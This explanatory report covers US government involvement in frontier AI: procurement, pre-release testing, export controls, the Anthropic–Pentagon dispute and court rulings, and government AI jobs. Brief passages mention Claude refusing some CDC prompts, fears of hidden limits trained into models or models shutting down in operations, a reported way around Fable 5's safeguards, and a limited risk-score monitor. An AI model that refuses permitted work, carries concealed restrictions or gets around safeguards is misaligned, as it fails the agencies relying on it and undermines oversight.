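# Direct government development and deployment of frontier AI: forms of US state involvement and their effects on government AI jobs

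## What direct government involvement in frontier AI means, and who works on AI in government

The US federal government buys advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models from private companies and tests some of them before the public can use them. Its national laboratories run supercomputers for AI research. In June 2026 it forced one company, Anthropic, to withdraw two of its models for a few weeks. Involvement is direct when the government itself pays for a model, holds it, tests it, gives orders about it or owns part of the company that makes it. A law that every company must follow is ordinary regulation. The distinction is not sharp, and testing before release could count as either.

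Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from a liberal think tank, treats the term as a moving benchmark, so a model stops being a frontier model when better ones arrive. An agency that needs a year to approve a model for its networks may therefore end up with one that is no longer at the frontier. The companies that train frontier AI are called frontier labs. The think tank puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some Chinese firms also building such models. "Covered frontier model" is a narrower, official category that dates from a June 2026 executive order and depends on how well a model performs at hacking and other cyber tasks.

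### Developing a model and deploying it

Developing a model means choosing its design and data, training it on a very large cluster of chips, and then training it further until it behaves as its makers want. Deploying it means putting the finished model to use. Development requires researchers and engineers who have run large training runs, few of whom work for the government, while deployment requires software engineers, security specialists, contract officers, lawyers, and people to teach the users.

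The government mostly deploys and tests frontier AI, while companies train it. For example, Palantir built the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and intelligence work, and a Pentagon office runs the program. When officials talk about "building AI capability", they often mean this kind of deployment, so a person who joins the government expecting to train models will be disappointed.

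### Ownership, control and decision rights

Ownership is a poor basis for classifying these arrangements because ownership and control do not always go together. In June 2026 the government owned no part of Anthropic but still kept two of the company's models from their users. It does own shares in the chipmaker Intel, but being a shareholder does not mean it runs the factories. At most of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, the government provides the funding and sets the missions, while contractors run daily operations.

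Direct government involvement in frontier AI is mainly a matter of who may decide what. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, focuses on custody, release authority, access and "ultimate decision rights", and treats seizure of a company as only the most extreme case. Five decision rights are enough to describe every form of involvement.

Funding is the power to start or stop paying for a model. Training covers what gets built, what data it is trained on and how it should behave. Custody means holding the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Release is the choice of when a model becomes available and to whom. Use covers what people may do with it afterwards. Companies usually decide this through usage terms, the conditions they set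 for customers, including the government.

| Arrangement | Funding | Training | Custody | Release | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Company and investors pay for the model; the agency pays for access | Company | Company or its cloud host, sometimes with a copy on a classified network | Company | Shared and often in dispute: usage terms against the agency's contract demands |
| Pre-release testing | Company; the government pays its own testers | Company | Company, which gives testers access | Company in law, though officials may press for delay or limits | Company, with some official say over early users |
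| Laboratory building | Congress, through the Energy Department; partner companies may contribute | Laboratory, under the department's direction | Laboratory, or a partner company by contract | Energy Department, with any partner | Energy Department and the agencies it works for |
| Orders and shareholdings | Private investors, plus the government where it buys shares | Company, within the limits of any order or shareholder vote | Company | Company, unless an order forbids it | Company, though an order may put government work first |
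| State-run project | Congress | Project leadership | Government | President or a delegate | President or a delegate |

The rows are simplified categories, and one model can fall into several. For example, a lab may sell a model to one agency, give it to another for testing, and receive an order about it from a third.

The table also leaves out the few cloud companies that rent frontier labs much of their computing and can affect release too. According to the public reporting that The Cairo Review relies on, Amazon Web Services alerted officials to a possible way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, which set off the June restrictions. The magazine reports that cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the decision. So the release column in the second row describes a practice that is a few months old and that nobody has publicly set out in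 writing.

Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over whether the company could rule out the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the dispute remains unsettled.

### Soft nationalization and the staged path

Nationalization ordinarily means transferring a private company or its assets to the state. In 2024, some forecasters expected this to happen to AI through a new version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The idea of soft nationalization, developed that year in response, is that the government will gradually tighten its control over the labs as national security concerns grow, but leave them in private hands.

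The argument is that full nationalization is expensive and awkward, and that the government does not need ownership because it has many other levers. Several of the labs' parent companies were already worth more than $1 trillion each in 2024, the labs are tightly bound up with the rest of those businesses, and American policymakers mostly believe that the country leads because of private competition. The 2024 version listed thirteen sets of levers. Mild ones include reporting duties and inspectors stationed inside a lab, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. Stronger ones include security clearances for researchers, official approval of large training runs, and a "golden share" that carries a veto over major company decisions. A complete buyout is the last resort.

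The argument assumes that the government will mainly pursue national security and will choose its policy tools sensibly to that end. That is a large assumption, and a vindictive or easily distracted government would choose different ones. The term "soft nationalization" is also very broad. It could cover the inspections and reporting duties that nearly every American industry has, or even buying software from a company, which hardly counts as nationalization. It is more useful to ask which decision right has moved, and to whom.

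The Cairo Review puts the same idea in order of time, with four stages:

1. Visibility: labs report on their models, large computing clusters and incidents, and let officials evaluate models.
2. Conditional permission: the government gains a say over certain releases, over who counts as a trusted user, and over dangerous cyber or biological capabilities.
3. Operational integration: labs run classified development work, depend on defense and intelligence contracts, and set aside capacity as the government directs.
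4. Seizure, which becomes a serious option only if the earlier stages disappoint the government or a crisis hits.

The magazine thinks Washington could become more involved if a model crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, officials learn about a big advance too late, the military comes to depend on frontier models, or there is a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough. It expects the labs to end up like defense contractors, private but closely tied to the state. It thinks outright takeover is unlikely because it would lead to fights over compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution. It also sees a drawback to the milder path, because each time Washington interferes with a release, foreign customers have more reason to prefer open models, particularly Chinese ones, which US officials cannot switch off.

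### How far the United States has gone

The government first sought visibility into frontier models. A 2023 order by President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. President Trump repealed that order, and officials now get information mostly by agreement with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The June order added a voluntary route for early government access. By August the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the security of classified networks, wanted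 access to "all" models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, though its deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

On September 29, the heads of six companies signed another agreement, a White House accord. They promised internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee to oversee these measures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

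The evidence for conditional permission is stronger than the administration's promise not to license models would suggest. The June order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls restrict what foreigners may receive, but these took both models off the market. By July 1 the department had agreed to lift them, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 model for June 26, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. In early July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved the wide release.

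The Center for American Progress calls this a licensing system in all but name. The think tank is critical of the administration, and Adam Conner, who wrote its piece, also made the same case in an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, so the two pieces count as one source. But the main facts about GPT-5.6 come from OpenAI's announcement and a public post by its chief executive, who called the delay "bad news". The inference from two cases to a system is weaker, because both cases arose within a month of each other, during an alarm about hacking.

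The administration's testing framework would settle the question, but the administration did not publish it after finishing it in early August. "We can't have secret, voluntary rules", the policy analyst Chris McGuire wrote at the time in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). In mid-October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

Parts of the third stage are also in place. According to reports in June, the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A national security memorandum from the same month orders a plan to secure enough computing power for the security agencies. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the memorandum and the executive order together as a turn to a "more cautious, custodial stance". Planning for computing power falls well short of telling a company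 which customers to serve first.

The US government has not seized any frontier AI lab. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization", and Trump has shown interest in the government owning shares in the labs. The Cairo Review interprets the bill as contingency planning, which seems right.

The United States has therefore reached the second stage, at least for models with strong hacking abilities, and has started on the third, without the compulsory reporting that belongs to the first. The stages are a fair list of what governments do, but governments follow them less strictly in order than the word "path" implies. Officials who can delay a release may still have no legal right to learn about the next training run.

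### The kinds of government AI staff

Five kinds of people do this work, and the differences matter more than job titles do.

Political appointees, whom the White House chooses and the president can dismiss at any time, fill most of the top posts. The Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff, has about 2,000 people, and roughly a tenth are appointees, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Appointees stay until the end of the administration at most, and often leave much sooner.

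Civil servants are career employees who stay when the president changes. They make up the vast majority of agency staff and a majority even in the Executive Office of the President. They are nonpartisan, but those who work in the White House must, like political appointees there, advance the administration's policies whatever their private views.

Term appointees hold federal jobs with a fixed end date. Agencies use these appointments to hire technologists who would not want a normal government career. The largest current program is Tech Force, which began in 2025 and is recruiting about 1,000 people for limited tours. The June memorandum also calls for a reserve of vetted outside experts whom agencies can call on when needed.

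Contractor staff work for a company, university or nonprofit that the government pays. They include most employees of the national laboratories and the Palantir engineers who work on Maven. They may know a system better than any official, but they cannot commit the government to a decision, and their job security depends on the contract.

Congressional staff work for members and committees. They draft laws, help set agency budgets and prepare hearings, but they don't run or test models. They nearly always stay with one party throughout their careers. Many posts require only a bachelor's degree, and promotion can come quickly.

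Military officers can fall into more than one of these groups, since they hold some of the key program posts and rotate out of them. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that in November 2026 the Pentagon would not confirm who was running Maven. An anonymous source said that the Army colonel who took over the program in August had already left the post.

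### A short map of the offices

A job seeker has to deal with a change of vocabulary first. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" on websites, in reports and in job titles. The order changed no statute and marks no technical milestone. It did change the names of several offices, so older guides now list places that seem not to exist. The fullest of those guides is Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, from June 2026, by an organization that places technical experts in federal offices. With later changes added, the main offices are these:

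- The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office with a few dozen staff, reportedly led the drafting of the June order.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy, also in the White House, advises on how to measure models' cyber abilities and helps to plan computing power for the security agencies.
- The Super Intelligence Force is a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology.
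- The NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, and its AI Security Center works with companies to protect theirs.
- CAISI evaluates models for the Commerce Department on $10 million a year. Its name since the rebranding is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce, administers export controls.
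- The Treasury helps to run the voluntary testing framework and leads a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds.
- The Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense, buys and fields military AI through its Super Intelligence Office, until recently the Chief Digital and AI Office.
- The Energy Department funds the national laboratories, which have supercomputers, weapons expertise and rooms for classified work.
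- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defends civilian federal networks. It had lost about a third of its staff in the year before June.
- The Office of Personnel Management sets up hiring programs, Tech Force among them.

Agencies' roles in AI change quickly. The Treasury had very little to do with AI policy at the start of 2026, but by June it had two of the main responsibilities under the executive order. The task force may change these roles again, and its planned system for labs to report breaches and other incidents will need staff. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael of the Department of War, is to build that system, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

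### Daily work, influence and career path

Three things about a government AI job depend heavily on the arrangement around it.

Daily work means the tasks a person spends their time on, such as writing and running tests on an unreleased model, negotiating usage terms, adapting a system to a classified network, or briefing a deputy secretary. People with the same title can do very different work. For example, an "AI specialist" may have full access to a frontier model in one office and none in another.

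Influence is the ability to change how somebody exercises a decision right. Some of it is formal, such as a legal power to spend money or block an export. Much of it is informal and comes from expertise, coordination between agencies or the trust of the person who signs. An evaluator at CAISI may know more about a model's dangers than anyone else in the government and still have no power to hold the model back. Access to the people with that power helps evaluators a lot, but it can reduce their independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Critics fear the office will soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. By then CAISI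 had also stopped publishing its evaluations, which removed another way for its staff to be heard.

Career path covers how a person gets in, how long the job lasts and who wants to hire them afterwards. Security clearances, which give official permission to see classified information, affect all three. Horizon warns that full clearance for the NSA and other intelligence agencies can take a year or more, while some of the work at CAISI, the Energy Department and the Treasury needs none. Even senior jobs can end quickly. In April 2026 CAISI's new director lost the job within days of getting it, and the next one resigned after a few months.

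## Buying companies' models and running them inside government

Companies finish training a model before the government buys it. The agency influences the product through the contract, so many of the government jobs involve negotiating contracts, carrying them out, or checking that the product does what the seller promised.

The fullest public account of such a purchase comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the company's model, Claude, got into government systems and how officials came to order its removal. Most of these facts are undisputed.

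### The steps of a purchase

A purchase starts with an office stating what it needs, sometimes in very broad terms. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to use AI across the department. Broad terms leave many details open, including which version of a model users will get. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the standard commercial version of Claude when the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix this, but the buyer might have avoided the problem by describing the agency's work in more detail.

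The office then chooses how to buy. It can contract directly with the lab, which defense offices often do through an "other transaction", a flexible agreement for prototypes that is exempt from most procurement rules. It can go through a prime contractor, which holds the main contract and hires other companies under it. Or it can order under a government-wide deal from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's common purchasing. The Department of War got Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, through other companies' platforms. Those companies, not the department, accepted Anthropic's usage policy, so a military unit that uses the model this way works under terms it didn't negotiate.

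Both the company and the product need security approval. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for Top Secret work. In June 2025 Claude received approval at the High level of FedRAMP, the government's cloud-security program, and at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. Those are the top levels for unclassified information, and a classified network needs further approval. Horizon reports that by June 2026 the NSA and Cyber Command (the military's cyber force) had begun studying how to run leading commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems.

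Anthropic gives up control of a model at installation, when it hands the model to the department or to a prime contractor. Lin found that the company can't open, change or switch off a Claude model running on the department's systems. It also can't patch a model as a software company would, so it has to train a new one to replace it. Before each replacement is used operationally, the department and its cloud providers test it on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic answers questions and responds to requests, but does not run or supervise the tests.

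Models come with usage terms, and monitoring is meant to show whether users follow them. On its commercial service, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything. Anthropic sees neither the scores nor the prompts. The usage terms on military work therefore have no technical enforcement, and Anthropic would learn that an official had broken them only if someone else reported it.

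Each new model requires another round of testing, so offices have to repeat this work more often than the contract renewal dates suggest. An office that skips a round falls behind the frontier. Removing a company's models also takes work. When the department decided to drop Claude, it gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems.

### The size of the deals

The July 2025 agreement was one of four that the Chief Digital and AI Office made that summer. The others, with Google, OpenAI and xAI, each had the same $200 million ceiling, which is the most the department may pay. Actual spending can be far lower. OpenAI made a new deal to supply the department after the break with Anthropic, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

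GenAI.mil is the department's generative AI platform, where military and civilian staff can use commercial models for everyday work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department said more than a million people had used it by February 2026.

The GSA's deals reach further. In August 2025 it arranged for agencies to get OpenAI's and Anthropic's products for $1 for the first year, and Anthropic's offer also covered Congress and the courts. The GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform that gives agencies a choice of models. An agency that rebuilds its work around one company's product during the first year will have little leverage to negotiate once the introductory price ends.

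These contracts matter less to the labs than the business that comes with them. Anthropic's agreement averaged at most $100 million a year, but the company told the court that the government's measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much, because defense contractors and other customers would leave too.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

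The dispute began in fall 2025, during talks about whether to add Claude to the GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause covering "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. The existing terms let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that pick and attack targets with no further human decision.

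For three months Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake could do, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. By February both sides were arguing in the press.

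Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to lift its restrictions. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or it might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to serve national defense, to get Claude without them.

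Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of War and others that relied on it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The GSA pulled Claude from USAi, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders.

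The department completed the paperwork afterwards. On March 2 Michael wrote a four-page memo describing Anthropic as a hostile company that might disable or alter its model during a war, and on March 3 Hegseth signed a formal designation. He used a power that Congress had created to let the department exclude suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage its systems. On March 4 Michael sent Amodei another draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

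### Who should set the limits

The department's best argument is that officials under an elected president answer for how the armed forces fight, while a software supplier answers to its owners. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects when the supplier of a mission-critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

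According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its two limits. Anthropic meant this as flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation would see it as having to ask a vendor for permission, which helps explain the objection.

The department also made a technical argument, which changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation. After the company showed that it had no way to do so, the department argued instead that Anthropic might train hidden limits into a future model before delivery. In a filing quoted by Law & Crime, Anthropic calls the original claim "a demonstrably false premise that he [Hegseth] now abandons".

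The revised worry is more credible than the first one. Training does give models habits of refusal, as the CDC found, and no test can cover every prompt a soldier might type. But this is true of every lab's models, and the department conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The worry justifies testing all of them hard and keeping a second supplier ready, but it is a poor reason to blacklist one.

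Anthropic's case rests partly on its experience of how Claude fails. Amodei told the department that the limits came from that experience and were not an attempt to second-guess military judgment. This is a strong argument about autonomous weapons, but it weakens as models become more reliable. The company has less special expertise on surveillance. Whether the law has fallen behind the technology is a question for Congress, which has not settled it.

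Anthropic also argues that if the department dislikes its terms, it can buy from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help it do. In the company's view, a failed negotiation does not require the government to drive away its other customers.

A "lawful use" limit also protects less than it seems to, because the Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in a department directive, 3000.09, which the department can rewrite without Congress. A company that agrees to "any lawful use" is therefore partly agreeing to whatever its customer decides later. The department takes a similar risk when it accepts a lab's usage policy, which the lab can also revise. The Cairo Review treats the quarrel as one over who defines the boundary between lawful, safe and strategically necessary use, and the two contract positions differ on who that should be.

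### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two different laws. The results so far conflict.

| Government action | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive to all agencies | Agencies stop using Anthropic products | Judge Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's directive on contractors | Military contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic | Judge Lin struck it down |
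| Designation under a defense procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Anthropic excluded from purchases for national security systems | Judge Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Claude excluded from the department's systems, including contractors' work on them | The D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Lin had suspended the first three measures in March and issued a final ruling against them on August 27. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing the government, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The department admitted procedural errors under the defense procurement law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also said the timing suggested pretext, since Michael prepared the factual basis for Hegseth's conclusion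 one business day after Hegseth announced it. The government's own actions also weakened its case. A few days before calling Anthropic a danger, it had threatened to force the company to provide its services because they were essential, and by April the NSA and NASA were reportedly deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was more deferential from the start. In April it declined to pause the other designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supply during a war, as quoted by MeriTalk. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The third judge, Karen Henderson, called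 the department's actions "spectacular overreach", Whitford (2026) reported in the legal news service MLex.

The judges split the same way on September 25. Katsas wrote that the department "had ample support" for finding a national security risk in the continued use of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make operations fail, and that it rejected the claim of retaliation. The two courts differ partly because they were applying different statutes, but they also disagree about motive, which the difference in statutes doesn't explain.

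On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it up because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. In the other lawsuit, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

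For now, the Pentagon excludes Anthropic, though much of the rest of the government remains open to it. After Lin's ruling, Michael said the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. A government lawyer had told the court that the department meant to finish phasing out Anthropic's products by September 30, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Other agencies were still using the company's Fable and Mythos models in late August, TechSpot reported.

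Even a complete victory in court would not restore Anthropic's contract. Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose its suppliers. She also rejected the company's argument that Trump exceeded the president's powers by telling agencies to stop using a product.

### What Memorandum 11 orders

Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on June 5, after the two designations but before the rulings on them. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), replaces one from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from governance first to speed first.

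The heads of the defense and intelligence agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to revise their purchasing so that their staff quickly get the most advanced models from several vendors. The aim is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Agencies are to use commercial products by default, but they may customize a model or develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial one unsuitable. This leaves a small opening for people who want to build AI inside government.

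The memorandum also addresses the central fear in the Anthropic case. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. According to Lin's findings, Claude Gov already met the technical part of this requirement. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a usage policy violates it, since such a policy forbids certain uses but cannot prevent them.

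Agency heads must direct the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, including work those companies do as subcontractors. An agency head may grant a waiver of up to one year if national security requires keeping the relationship, and must personally report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

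For classified and military systems, the memorandum called for a good deal of further rule-writing:

- a policy on governing AI in national security systems, due within 90 days, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, and the committee that sets security rules for those systems;
- an update of the autonomous weapons directive within the same 90 days, with a review every year after that;
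- standard methods for testing AI used in national security, due within 120 days;
- shared exchanges of data and models that work across separate secure networks;
- a classified annex on sensitive issues.

The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for civil liberties. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's assurances about rights and liberties as lip service. The assurances arguably rest on the good faith of the people in charge, because the text gives nobody a right to enforce them in court. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements. If they do, much of the principles' practical meaning will depend on the officials who draft the clauses.

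### The jobs, and what gives them weight

A contracting officer is the only official in the chain, regardless of rank, who can legally sign for the government and commit its money. A careful officer can therefore insist that a vague request be made precise. Hegseth's January order took away officers' choice over one clause, but they still have a say over many others. Contracts can specify who may read the logs, how much notice a lab must give before withdrawing a model, and how many months of help the agency gets if it leaves. They can also define terms such as "surveillance" and "autonomous", which each cover a wide range of systems. Workable definitions might have narrowed the Anthropic dispute considerably.

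Lawyers do much of that drafting, which covers intellectual property as well as usage terms. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the Pentagon's inconsistent approach to intellectual property in AI systems and traces part of the problem to its earlier purchase of Project Maven. If the government pays a company to adapt a model to its own data, someone has to decide who owns the result. An agency that gives up those rights may be unable to take the work to another supplier.

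Chief AI officers coordinate how an agency adopts AI and what rules its staff follow. Their influence depends heavily on what other roles they hold, because an officer without access to the agency's head has to persuade people who can ignore the advice. At the Treasury, Paras Malik is chief AI officer, runs the office in charge of AI adoption and is counselor to the secretary, according to Horizon.

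Testers must pass a new model before it can go into operational use. They are also best placed to judge whether a supplier's product has hidden limits, which became the department's main complaint against Anthropic. Lin noted that the administrative record contained no discussion of the department's ability to test each model, or explanation of why testing would fall short. A written assessment from the testers would have helped one side or the other. The memorandum's demand for speed will put pressure on testers, because testing is the most obvious step to shorten.

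The Anthropic case shows that staff can lose influence quickly. An under secretary and a chief executive handled the negotiation themselves, and Trump announced the ban in a social media post while the two were still exchanging drafts. Most staff learned of the decision when they had to carry it out. The following Monday, Department of Health and Human Services employees were told to find out what depended on Claude and what could replace it.

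Even then, an agency's wording mattered. The Treasury announced that it was "terminating all use" of Anthropic products, and Lin ruled that it had acted unlawfully. The Department of Veterans Affairs may have avoided the same ruling by using more cautious wording. It suspended access until it received further guidance, and Lin found no final action to rule against.

Dependence on one supplier weakens all these people. A lawyer can hold out for better terms only if the agency can do without the product, and a tester's bad report has little effect when no alternative is ready. This dependence put the Pentagon in an awkward position in February. Hegseth told Amodei that there were many other vendors, but he also threatened to compel the company to keep supplying, and then allowed six months for the switch. TechSpot reports that the military had used Claude in the January raid in Venezuela and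 in the war with Iran. With a tested second model, staff could have credibly threatened to leave.

The government also depends on these models through its contractors. Trade associations told the court that their members did not know what to do about government products that already included work Claude had helped produce. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival's model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. Buying from several vendors, as the memorandum requires, should help, although it means more contracts, approvals and testing for the same staff. It will help less if the replacement becomes just as hard to remove. In that case, The Cairo Review predicts that the state will demand assured access and the power to override a company's limits, which is closer to control than to buying.

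These jobs are fairly portable. Contracting officers and procurement lawyers can move between agencies, and the government will need them under any arrangement that leaves the labs in private hands. Outside government, law firms advise AI suppliers on the same clauses, and Crowell & Moring sent clients an alert within a week of the memorandum. Testers can move to the labs or to the cloud providers, which test the same models. Chief AI officers' prospects vary more because some are career officials and others are political appointees. The least portable skill is close knowledge of one company's product. In March 2026, officials who had spent a year building their agency's tools around Claude had to start again with another product.

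## Testing models before release and restricting who may use them

A buyer can turn down a model but has no say over who else gets it. The government can have that say without owning anything, either by testing a model before release and pressing the developer for changes, or by using a legal power to keep certain people from receiving it. President Trump's June 2 order set up a voluntary testing program. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which the order does not mention, to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

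### What the June order sets up

In May, the White House abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical draft of the order after it had already invited top AI executives, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Horizon cites reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, intervened to delay an earlier version, and that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, pushed for a voluntary program.

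The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a secret test of how well a model performs advanced cyber tasks. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

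The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and officials elsewhere in the Department of War. None of them has a veto. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, has a consulting role in the program's design but no listed role in the determination. The definition considers only cyber ability, so it would exclude a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a chemical weapon.

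The order then describes a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer may:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so a company that follows every step could wait much longer than a month before selling its model to the general public.

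The order gives officials few explicit powers over the results. They may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and their access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. They can also help choose the early partners. The order separately directs CISA to help agencies, local governments and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cyber defense tools, including covered models where appropriate. It does not let officials delay or block a release, a point the administration has emphasized, according to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*.

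The promise not to license models covers only what the testing section itself authorizes. A later clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, including export control. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

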